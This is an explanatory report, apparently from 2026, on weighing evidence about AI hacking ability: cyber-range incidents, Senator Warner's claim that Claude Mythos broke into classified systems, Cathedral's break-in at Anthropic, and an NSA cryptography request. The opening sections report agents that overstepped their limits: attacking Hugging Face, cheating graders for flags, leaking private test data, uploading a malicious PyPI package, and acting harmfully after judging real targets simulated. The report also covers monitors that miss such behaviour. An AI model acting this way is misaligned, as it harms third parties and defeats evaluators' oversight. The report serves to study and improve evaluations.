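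Cheating can also corrupt the score. The public version of ExploitGym checks that a model used the assigned flaw, but OpenAI's internal version checked only for the correct flag. Such a grader counts a cheated flag as a success unless someone removes the run afterwards, so its scores aren't comparable with those from the public version. Most of the agents already had their flags by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read about the public version's stricter check. They gained nothing from these further attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset, where future models might learn from it.

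Confidence intervals for a success rate normally assume that no run affects another. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agent reused a login credential left by another developer's model. The nine Mythos 5 runs therefore can't count as nine independent decisions to overstep the limits. If any of those runs had solved the range using what another agent had left, the success wouldn't have shown that the model could do it alone.

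These incidents also don't show how often models overstep in ordinary use. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs at AISI. Anthropic then built a faulty CTF task that couldn't be solved within its scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

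OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and scaffold could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude also never ask it to break into anything, so the test results may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Six bad runs out of 141,006 is also a poor estimate, because the total may include many runs in which Claude never had a connection.

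### What evaluators are changing

AISI's staff must now justify any internet access in a cyber range. The institute is also adding finer controls on what agents can reach, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task has correct instructions and can be solved by the intended route.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets similar rules for outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The firms should keep tests offline by default, verify the isolation before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin. Prompts should list the permitted targets and actions, and should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no access. If such a claim is false, it gives the model a reason to treat real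 websites as simulated. Anthropic went further with its own internal evaluations and cut their live web access in October, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or evaluation. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

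Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have wrongly classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Even so, a sealed network is safer than monitoring because it doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the model's intentions correctly.

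### How much realism do the changes cost?

Taking tests offline seems to limit them only modestly for attacks on a company's network, since GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time without internet access. Evaluators can also install the likely tools in advance. Working offline is more limiting for attacks that depend on deceiving people or using outside services, but evaluators should not test those on strangers.

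Explicit limits have a smaller downside. A criminal wouldn't obey them, but a model that does will spend its effort on the task the evaluator wants to measure. They also seem to work on some models. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 persisted despite the evidence, which is a good reason not to rely on limits alone.

Live monitoring could lower scores by stopping legitimate runs, because an agent exploring a range can look much like one trying to escape from it. Evaluators should publish how many runs their monitors stopped. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a model failed or was interrupted.

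The requirement that tasks be solvable may have the greatest drawback. A strict rule would exclude searches for zero-days and ranges without a planted route, such as Zero Energy, and these tests are among the most informative about new abilities.

For those tests, it would make more sense to give the model an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is already training models to report a broken task or stop safely when they can't complete it. With that option, some models might give up on tasks they could have solved, which would lower their scores slightly. But human attackers also abandon difficult targets, so the option makes a test only slightly less realistic.

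## Did Claude Mythos break into classified US systems?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos probably found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems during an authorized exercise in spring 2026. It may also have broken into some of them, as Senator Mark Warner said that June. But no participant has published evidence, and the anonymous officials who corrected Warner did not dispute much of his claim.

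### What Warner said

On 11 June 2026, the Senate Banking Committee held an open hearing on AI policy. Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, argued that the government shouldn't rely on AI companies to volunteer their models for testing. He said "this tool broke into almost all of our classified systems", and that it had needed only hours, not weeks. He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command, General Joshua Rudd.

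Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* has the longest published version of Warner's words. Just before the famous sentence, Warner said "thank God it was Anthropic", and just after it he warned against depending on "a less ethical CEO" and voluntary tests. A blog is a weak source for a quotation, but the famous sentence matches the version that the Associated Press (AP) later printed, and anyone can check the rest against the committee's webcast of the hearing.

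Warner was praising Anthropic and mentioned the break-ins in passing to support an argument about regulation. He said that the head of the NSA "came and said" it, but it is unclear whether Rudd was speaking to Warner alone or to a group, and whether Warner was quoting Rudd or summarizing him. Warner is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so Rudd could plausibly have briefed him on such an exercise. But a senator summarizing a technical briefing from memory could easily say "broke in" when he had been told "found a way in".

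The remark came from a senator and wasn't testimony, although several news outlets later called it that. Testimony comes from witnesses, and the Senate Banking Committee's official notice of the hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four. They came from a trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, and three policy organisations, the Hudson Institute, the American Enterprise Institute and AI Now. A senator at a hearing takes no oath and doesn't have to answer questions about where a statement came from.

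Rudd testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) on 28 April, in an open session that followed a classified one. If he had made the statement there, other senators could have asked him which systems he meant and how the model had got in. No one from the NSA was among the witnesses on 11 June to answer those questions.

### How the remark became "NSA confirms"

The remark drew little attention at first. Much of the hearing was about other subjects, and the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) shows the committee's senior Democrat asking about AI companies' debts and chip exports to China.

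On 14 June The Economist accurately quoted Warner's sentence in an article about new US restrictions on Anthropic's models. It named Rudd as his source but added no caveats. According to Tom's Hardware, the quotation went viral about a week later. By then, as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* recounts, social media users had turned it into "NSA confirms a breach", though the NSA had confirmed nothing.

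News sites also made smaller but important changes to Warner's claim. On 21 June the news app Inshorts published a summary by Mishra (2026), *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*. The headline omits Warner's "almost" and names the NSA as the victim. Warner had said "our classified systems", which could mean the NSA's, the military's or the whole government's. The same day, International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* kept the "almost" and noted that no agency had publicly confirmed the claim. It also described the claim as covering nearly every classified system that the model "was tested against". Warner didn't say that, but it is much more plausible. The US government has a great many classified systems, and testers need permission for each network they attack, so they could hardly have tried almost all of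 them in a few weeks.

TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*, published on 22 June, called the remark "Senate testimony" and added in its headline that the break-in "would explain the ban". According to the article, no government agency had confirmed the claim.

Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, who wrote its article, tried to correct the record on X on 21 June (the date given in International Business Times' *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*). He wrote that it would be "a mistake to read that literally" and that he should have added caveats. He also guessed that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". Within a day, Tom's Hardware mistakenly reported this guess as fact, writing that the testers had combined Mythos with other "defensive" tools.

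Joshi later posted an update, which readers copied to the discussion site Hacker News. A US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd, who did say "hours, not weeks" but was talking about a red-team test of internal networks. The update doesn't explain what Warner got wrong. Testers can break into a system during an authorized exercise, and Warner's quoted words don't imply that the attack was hostile. The official may have been correcting the social media version more than Warner's own account.

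Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, told Straight Arrow that corrections often fail to reach people who believed the original claim. Journalists who had read later reports also repeated some of the errors. On about 25 June, TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* said that Warner "testified" and called him "another witness" to what Mythos could do.

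### The Associated Press report

The most detailed account of the exercise, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), appeared on 23 June. In it, an anonymous US official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing. Mythos identified "certain vulnerabilities within hours", but the official said this didn't mean that it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

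The official's statement is better evidence than Warner's remark because a reporter questioned someone who was willing to discuss the exercise. The official also distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it, which Warner had not done. But the official did not fully deny a break-in. Mythos could have exploited the flaws the next day, human testers could have exploited them, or nobody may have tried. The official also did not dispute that the flaws affected almost all of the systems tested.

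The correction is also no easier to check than the original claim. Readers can't tell whether the official took part in the exercise, read a report on it or heard about it from a colleague. Agencies that have just learned of holes in their secret networks would prefer "found vulnerabilities" to "broke in", and Warner's case for compulsory testing was stronger if the model had broken in. These motives are a reason not to treat the official's version as settled, though they don't show that either man's source was wrong. Joshi and Finley may also have spoken to the same official, in which case there is only one correction.

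Some careful coverage was slightly too reassuring. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, explained the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them, and noted that the account rested on one unnamed official. But she also wrote that there was "no claim that any real system was compromised". Warner had made such a claim, unless he meant copies of the systems.

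Neither Warner nor Rudd appears to have clarified the remark in public since, though Warner has returned to the policy argument. On 4 August Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) published a letter in which he and four other Democratic senators called for consistent rules on frontier models instead of case-by-case decisions. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director said later that month that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The NSA has a leading part in the government's voluntary testing programme, but the deputy director didn't say which companies had joined. The agency's interest in the models is consistent with a striking result from Mythos, but it would probably want access anyway.

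### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

| Question | Public accounts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Was the exercise authorized? | Officials told both Finley and Joshi that it was a test; Warner's words are compatible with this | Agreed |
| Did Mythos find vulnerabilities? | The official quoted by Finley said so, and Warner's claim implies it | Agreed |
| What took hours? | Breaking in, according to Warner; finding certain vulnerabilities, according to the official | Disputed |
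| Did Mythos exploit anything? | Warner said it broke in; the official said only that quick discovery didn't mean quick exploitation | Disputed |
| How many systems were affected? | "Almost all", according to Warner; the official gave no number | Unconfirmed |
| Which systems were they? | Classified or highly sensitive government systems, with no names | Unknown |
| Were they live or replicas? | Joshi's official mentioned "internal networks", which could describe either | Unknown |
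| Did Mythos start with access to the network or the source code? | No official account | Unknown |
| How much did people or other tools help? | Joshi's guess about other tools | Unknown |
| Were defenders trying to stop it? | No official account | Unknown |
| Have the agencies fixed the flaws? | No official account | Unknown |

The officials' accounts could describe different kinds of work. Project Glasswing mostly involves searching software for flaws, so the account given to Finley would fit a review of source code. The account given to Joshi sounds more like an attack from inside a network. The exercise may have included both, and in that case "almost all of our classified systems" could refer to shared software that almost all of those systems run.

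Which Mythos model the agencies used is also uncertain. Claude Mythos Preview is the most likely candidate, because Project Glasswing began with it and the exercise was over, or at least well under way, by 11 June. The newer Mythos 5 is also possible, because some NSA staff had it by June, as shown by the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Access varied between agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, got full use of Mythos Preview only around 10 June, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

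### Explanations that are only conjecture

Commentators have filled these gaps with theories, and readers could mistake some of them for reporting. Virtual Uncle says "the credible reading" is that the NSA used replicas of its classified networks. The post cites no source, and no official has mentioned replicas, though a cautious agency might well use them.

A Hacker News commenter wrote that Joshi had admitted the testers were professionals who already had access to the classified network and merely worked faster with Mythos. The commenter presented this as a quotation, but nothing in Joshi's update matches it, and another reader called it "not even remotely close". The claim is still a reasonable guess, since testers of classified networks often have to start inside them.

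Other commenters attributed the result more to weak networks than to the model's ability. They said classified systems rely on isolation for much of their security and run a lot of old commercial software, so a competent human tester with inside access could also break into them. If so, Warner's claim could be nearly true but would be little evidence of Mythos's skill. One of them, who was anonymous and gave no evidence, said he had once found a simple flaw in both the unclassified and the secret US military networks.

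The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim*, a blog post from 21 June, was more careful. It pointed out that Warner's sentence was then the only primary source, with no incident report, technical bulletin or list of systems to support it. The AP report has since added an official's account, but no document.

Published tests make a limited version of the claim believable. Mythos Preview sometimes took over AISI's small, undefended company network when it started from inside, so it could plausibly break into a poorly maintained government network from an employee's account. The tests offer much less support for near-total success within hours, or for an attack that started outside the network.

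### Did the exercise lead to the June order?

On 12 June, the day after Warner spoke, the US government imposed an export control that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Many people assumed the two events were connected. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, to the public on 9 June. The export control was separate from the executive order of 2 June on voluntary testing. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the earlier order had explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

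The order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every customer's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. TechSpot reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice. AISI was among those who lost access, according to Straight Arrow.

The government's stated concern was a jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it, had reported the method to the Commerce Department. Lawfare says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with officials, who took it to Anthropic and felt the company dismissed their concerns. The administration had also asked Anthropic to delay the release, without success. Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and thought the order was unwarranted.

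No published evidence links the order to the exercise. The timing is weak evidence of a link because the exercise took place before the hearing, and the government presumably didn't learn its own test results from Warner. TechSpot says the exercise "sharpened" the government's position, but quotes no one in government saying so.

The blog Virtual Uncle makes the best argument for a connection. It argues that Anthropic could fix a jailbreak but couldn't remove the model's underlying skill without making it less useful, so the slow progress towards lifting the ban suggested that the skill was the real concern. This argument became weaker when the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as reported in Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), because Mythos had presumably not become any worse at hacking in those 18 days.

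An indirect connection is more plausible. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so officials who had watched an unrestricted Mythos find vulnerabilities in classified systems would have had more reason to fear a jailbreak of Fable 5. But no official has publicly given that as a reason.

Shortly after the order, more than 100 security experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to withdraw it. In a letter quoted by Finley, they wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many signatories already used other models for security work, including ones that anyone can download. They argued that taking a strong defensive tool away from Americans "without a good reason" was dangerous while the country's adversaries were advancing.

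The signatories had an interest in getting the models back. Their description "not uniquely good" was also more accurate for some skills than others. GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert CTFs, but not on ExploitBench. The letter was a response to the export order and doesn't address the exercise. But if the signatories were right, the agencies might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with another company's model. A foreign government that the order was meant to keep away from Mythos might have done the same.

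## How should a public claim be weighed against a documented test?

A public claim about a test deserves more weight when it comes from someone close to the test and describes exactly what the model did. Documented tests usually do better on both counts, although some claims prove accurate and some published tests contain serious mistakes. The same seven questions apply to both:

1. Who saw the test? Someone who ran it or read its logs can describe what happened. Someone who attended a briefing knows only what the briefer chose to mention.
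2. How many people did the account pass through? People who retell a story tend to keep the result and drop the conditions. Senator Warner's remark about Mythos had passed through at least General Rudd and Warner himself before any journalist heard it.
3. What exactly did the model achieve? "Broke in" could mean anything from finding a flaw in source code to copying files from a live network.
4. What were the conditions? The most important are the model's starting access, its safeguards, any human help and whether defenders tried to stop it.
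5. How many attempts failed? One break-in means much more after two attempts than after two thousand.
6. Who gains if people believe the claim? An interest doesn't make a claim false, but people rarely invent facts that hurt them.
7. What could prove it wrong? If a claim names a system, a model and a date, the system's owner can contradict it. A claim about "almost all" classified systems gives the public nothing specific to check.

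It makes sense to start with what the speaker claims the model achieved. If the claim is only that a model found flaws, there may be little to dispute, because published tests already show that models can do that.

### How intelligence agencies rate their sources

Intelligence analysts often have to judge reports they can't check themselves. The rules for American analysts are in *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. Under the directive, analysts must, among other things, describe the quality of their sources, explain what they are unsure of, separate evidence from assumptions and consider other explanations.

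The directive also fixes the meaning of probability words, so that "likely" means 55–80%, "almost certain" means 95–99%, and "almost no chance" means 1–5%. Likelihood and confidence are separate in the directive. For example, an analyst might give a 50% chance both to a coin landing heads and to a coup in an unfamiliar country, but would have far more confidence in the figure for the coin. But the directive doesn't define levels of confidence, so "high confidence" can mean different things at different agencies.

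The Admiralty scale, which NATO also uses, gives the source a letter and the information a number. *Admiralty Scale*, a version for use in software, lists these labels:

| Source | | Information | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
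| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

NATO's rules, which the researcher Valentina Dragos reproduces, require analysts to judge the letter, which rates the source's reliability, independently of the number, which rates the claim's credibility. A source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular claim is true. Warner might deserve a B on intelligence matters because he sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, but his claim that Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems within hours probably deserves no better than a 3.

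Readers would give an F to the anonymous official who told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities, because they can't tell who the official is. The reporter could give a better rating, so the F is not a criticism of the official. The information could still earn a 2, since it fits both Warner's account and the published tests.

The scale is less reliable for fast-moving technology because, under NATO's rules, analysts should rate information "improbable" (5) if it contradicts earlier reports or conflicts sharply with a target's established behaviour. In the summer of 2026, an analyst who applied that rule to AI models might have given a 5 to a report that one could reliably take over a hardened network. A few months later, AISI's Zero Energy results showed that two models could do so in a simulation. A claim that contradicts past results still needs good evidence, but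 past results are a poor guide to what newer AI models can do.

### Who is speaking, and in what role?

News stories often describe anything an official says as testimony or confirmation. The differences matter because each kind of statement gives the speaker a different reason to be careful:

| Kind of statement | Reason to trust it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony | A witness who lies risks prosecution, and members can ask follow-up questions | The witness may be repeating what others said |
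| Prepared statement | The witness, and often the witness's agency, checked the wording beforehand | It may leave out awkward details |
| Member's remark | The member's reputation is at stake | The member may have misremembered a briefing |
| Anonymous briefing | The reporter knows who the official is and can ask questions | Readers can't judge the official's access or motives |
| Published report | Outsiders can examine the method and ask for corrections | The method may be faulty |

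The US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say in congressional proceedings. This lets them raise matters that officials would rather keep quiet, but it also means they face few consequences for a careless remark.

An official record can help readers identify the speaker. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Nomination of Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) lists his questionnaire and the written questions from before and after his confirmation hearing separately from the hearing itself. Senators also publish their own remarks. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2025) posted his opening remarks at an earlier hearing on threats to the United States, in which he used the phrase "according to reports" for part of a story that had broken the day before. Phrases like this show that the senator was relying on the press, but they are easy to lose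 when someone shortens a quotation.

A more formal statement isn't always better evidence. An oath makes a witness more likely to be honest, but not better informed. An anonymous engineer who ran a test may describe it more accurately than an agency director who testifies under oath after reading a one-page summary.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

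On the most serious interpretation of Warner's remark, Mythos entered live classified networks from outside. Before hearing the remark, a reader might give this a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19, because such networks normally have no direct connection to the internet. Suppose the reader judges the remark twice as likely if this interpretation is true than if it is false. The ratio isn't higher because Warner might have said much the same thing if Mythos had attacked a replica or started from an employee's account. The odds become 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 10%.

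Next, an official says that Mythos found vulnerabilities within hours, which doesn't mean it could exploit them that fast. The reader thinks an official would be one-fifth as likely to say this if the model had entered live networks from outside as if it hadn't. This lowers the odds that it had to 0.4 to 19, a probability of about 2%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | After the remark | After the correction |
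|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% |
| Starting odds of 1 to 4 (20%) | 33% | 9% |
| Starting odds of 1 to 99 (1%) | 2% | 0.4% |
| Remark ten times as likely if true | 34% | 10% |
| Correction half as likely if true | 10% | 5% |
| Correction equally likely either way | 10% | 10% |

The last row is for readers who think officials would play down the result whatever happened, so the correction doesn't change the probability. The claim remains unlikely under all of these assumptions, but a final probability of 10% would be a much stronger reason to investigate than one of 0.4%.

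Five articles quoting the same remark by Warner should count as one piece of evidence. If a reader treated them as independent, each doubling the odds, the probability would rise from 5% to 63%. Similarly, a reader who counted the official's correction twice, because two journalists had spoken to the same person, would end up at 0.4% instead of 2%.

The same evidence can support a weaker claim much better, such as the claim that Mythos exploited at least one flaw anywhere in the exercise, including on a replica. A reader might start at even odds, since published tests show that the model can exploit flaws. If the remark is three times as likely when this claim is true as when it is false, and the correction is 0.7 times as likely, the probability rises to about 68%. A reader can therefore doubt the dramatic version of Warner's claim and still think the weaker one is probably true.

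### Did Cathedral's agents break into Anthropic?

Cathedral is a cybersecurity startup founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's now-defunct cost-cutting body. In October 2026 it said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, writes that the claim came from a draft report that The Washington Post had reviewed. The agents used flaws in other companies' business software to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

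Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had got into a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems and reached business contact details and some basic user account records. This is the best evidence in the case and leaves little doubt that Cathedral got in, because the admission embarrassed Anthropic and the company could check its own records. Anthropic added that the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or the parameters of its models. It has an obvious interest in saying so, and no outsider has published a check of this claim.

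The 12-hour figure is less informative than it sounds because, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had already spent several days trying and failing to breach its software directly. If that meant three days of continuous work, the whole effort took about 84 hours, seven times as long. The 12-hour figure may be accurate for the route that worked, but a real attacker would also have to spend time on the routes that failed.

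It is also unclear whether the entire test was authorized. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that it took place under a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's systems and report what they find. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules by not disclosing all of its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its data access to an absolute minimum. The programme also couldn't, by itself, authorize attacks on systems belonging to Anthropic's suppliers. A reviewer could settle much of this by comparing Cathedral's logs with Anthropic's.

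The two companies disagree most about how much the break-in matters. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. Anthropic also has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026). An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration worried that Chinese hackers could use similar flaws. Both could be right, since Anthropic was describing what had happened to its own systems and the official was worried about future attacks, perhaps on other companies.

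Both companies had reasons to present the facts in their own favour. Cathedral sells AI-driven security to the military and had raised $160 million, so a well-known victim was good advertising. One of its founders had reportedly been involved in the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. The safest approach is to accept the facts both companies agree on and treat their descriptions of the danger as opinions.

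The case is much weaker evidence of what AI models can do than of a break-in. The public doesn't know which flaws the agents exploited or which suppliers' software contained them, and press accounts don't establish how much people directed the agents. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. That is a useful detail about a live, monitored target, but without a timeline nobody can tell how far the agents had got when they were detected.

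### Did the NSA ask for a pause in cryptography research?

On 2 December 2026, US agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now used to keep messages and payments private. The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on the subject. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, says the newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, who said the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

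On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. They confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had restricted access to the findings and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They announced no pause but didn't deny that the NSA had asked for one.

That silence is not a denial, though readers could easily mistake it for one. The NSA might have made the request and the companies might have refused it, or accepted the small team but not the pause. The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They would have had more reason to cite it if someone had asked them to slow down, so their statement may even be weak evidence that the NSA made the request.

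On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause such work, and added that it was "unclear if all did". VandeHei's unnamed sources may have been the same people who spoke to The New York Times, so the second story might add little independent support. Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) described the NSA as pushing back on the reports. The NSA knows what it asked for, so its response counts against those reports. But the agency could say it isn't slowing AI and still have made a narrow request about cryptography.

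It seems likely, which the directive defines as a 55–80% probability, that the government made some request to pause or limit the work. This estimate deserves low confidence because the supporting accounts are anonymous and the agency disputes them. It is unclear whether any company paused.

The discoveries are better supported than the pause, since both companies and the government acknowledge them, but nobody has said exactly what they are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies named no affected algorithm. It also notes an apparent conflict between two official notices of 2 December. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three agencies, including the NSA, jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments can be right if the danger lies mostly in the future,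 since someone who copies encrypted files today could read them years later, once a practical attack exists.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption is imminent. In VandeHei's less comforting account, the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. A mathematical weakness differs from a usable attack much as a vulnerability differs from an exploit, and the joint statement gives no indication of how large the gap is in this case.

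Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) separates the claims that readers can check from those they have to take on trust. For example, customers may be able to see whether the companies keep their promise to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, by the first half of 2027. But outsiders cannot check the claim that the weaknesses leave the new standards unaffected without knowing what the weaknesses are.

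Anthropic's earlier findings in cryptography are examples of claims that others can check. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and described how the researchers had weakened it. Other experts could run an attack on a smaller version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the secret key. The second result, on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher, was harder to confirm because it was a gain in speed, which nobody could demonstrate so simply. Even so, experts knew which cipher to study and what result to look for.

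### What if the best evidence is secret?

The main objection to giving documented tests more weight is that it favours whoever is free to publish. The people who attacked a classified network may know more about what AI can do to one than any public evaluator. They can't release the logs without helping spies, so a reader who ignores their claims will be badly informed about the systems that matter most.

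The objection is right about the evidence, and the lack of a public report proves little either way. But someone who hears a one-sentence summary doesn't have the secret evidence, and the summary can be inaccurate even if the logs are good. Warner and the official who corrected him may both have relied on the same excellent records, yet they gave the public different impressions.

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* sets rules for how intelligence analysts cite their sources, even in secret documents. An official speaking publicly could at least say whether the account came from someone who took part in the test, a written report or a conversation.

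People with security clearances could also check a claim and publish only their conclusion. The NSA has an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can examine the agency's records. The Defense Department's inspector general reviewed the military's red teams in 2012, and the public learned that many of the flaws the teams found had not been fixed. An inspector could likewise report on the Mythos exercise without naming a network, saying, for example, whether the model exploited anything and whether the systems were live.

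ODNI's *Objectivity* describes another safeguard, a 2004 law that requires someone to be responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence products are objective and independent of political considerations. But that person reviews analysis, and the records of a penetration test may not count as analysis, so an inspector general or a panel of outside experts with security clearances would be better suited to review them.

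Warner and Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, could also read the records and write a short joint description of the exercise. It would be more convincing than a statement from either alone, because they belong to opposing parties and would have to agree on the wording.

An agency could also publish a cryptographic hash of its test report, a short code computed from the document that reveals nothing useful about its contents. An altered document would produce a different code. If the agency declassified the full report ten years later, anyone could confirm that nobody had rewritten it, though not that its findings were right.

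These checks are imperfect because inspectors depend on the agency for records and cleared experts often hope for more government work. The public would still get a secondhand account, but from someone who had read the logs and had less to gain from a particular answer.

How much evidence people need depends on what they plan to do. Suppose a company can spend £10,000 on a precaution against a break-in that would cost it £1 million. The precaution pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the break-in by more than one percentage point, so even a doubtful warning may be enough. A government that wants to ban a model or make testing compulsory would place a much larger burden on others, and should have to present stronger evidence than an anonymous briefing.

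### How documented tests can mislead

Publishing a test lets outsiders find mistakes in it, but doesn't prevent them. The evaluator may be wrong about the conditions of its own test, as Anthropic and Irregular were about internet access in their capture-the-flag tests. The State of AI reports that neither company noticed the mistake until Anthropic reviewed its records in July 2026. If they had published the results in June, they would have in good faith described the tests as offline, and a careful reader would have believed them.

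The scores would not have revealed the error, because a table of captured flags does not record a model's other actions. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes one run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Evaluators should therefore keep complete logs and let outsiders inspect some of them, including logs of runs that looked normal.

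Selective publication is harder to detect because every published number can be true. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least six times in a series of ten. If an evaluator ran ten such series and published only the best, it would have a 38% chance of reporting at least six successes. Readers can guard against this by asking how many tests the evaluator ran in total, and evaluators can help by announcing their plans in advance.

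A sound test can also measure something other than what the reader wants to know. For example, a headline about "hacking companies" uses the Zero Energy result to make a claim about something AISI didn't test. The seven questions apply to that headline as much as to a senator's remark. Unlike the remark, though, the headline is based on a test whose flaws AISI disclosed, so a reader who reads beyond the headline can allow for them.
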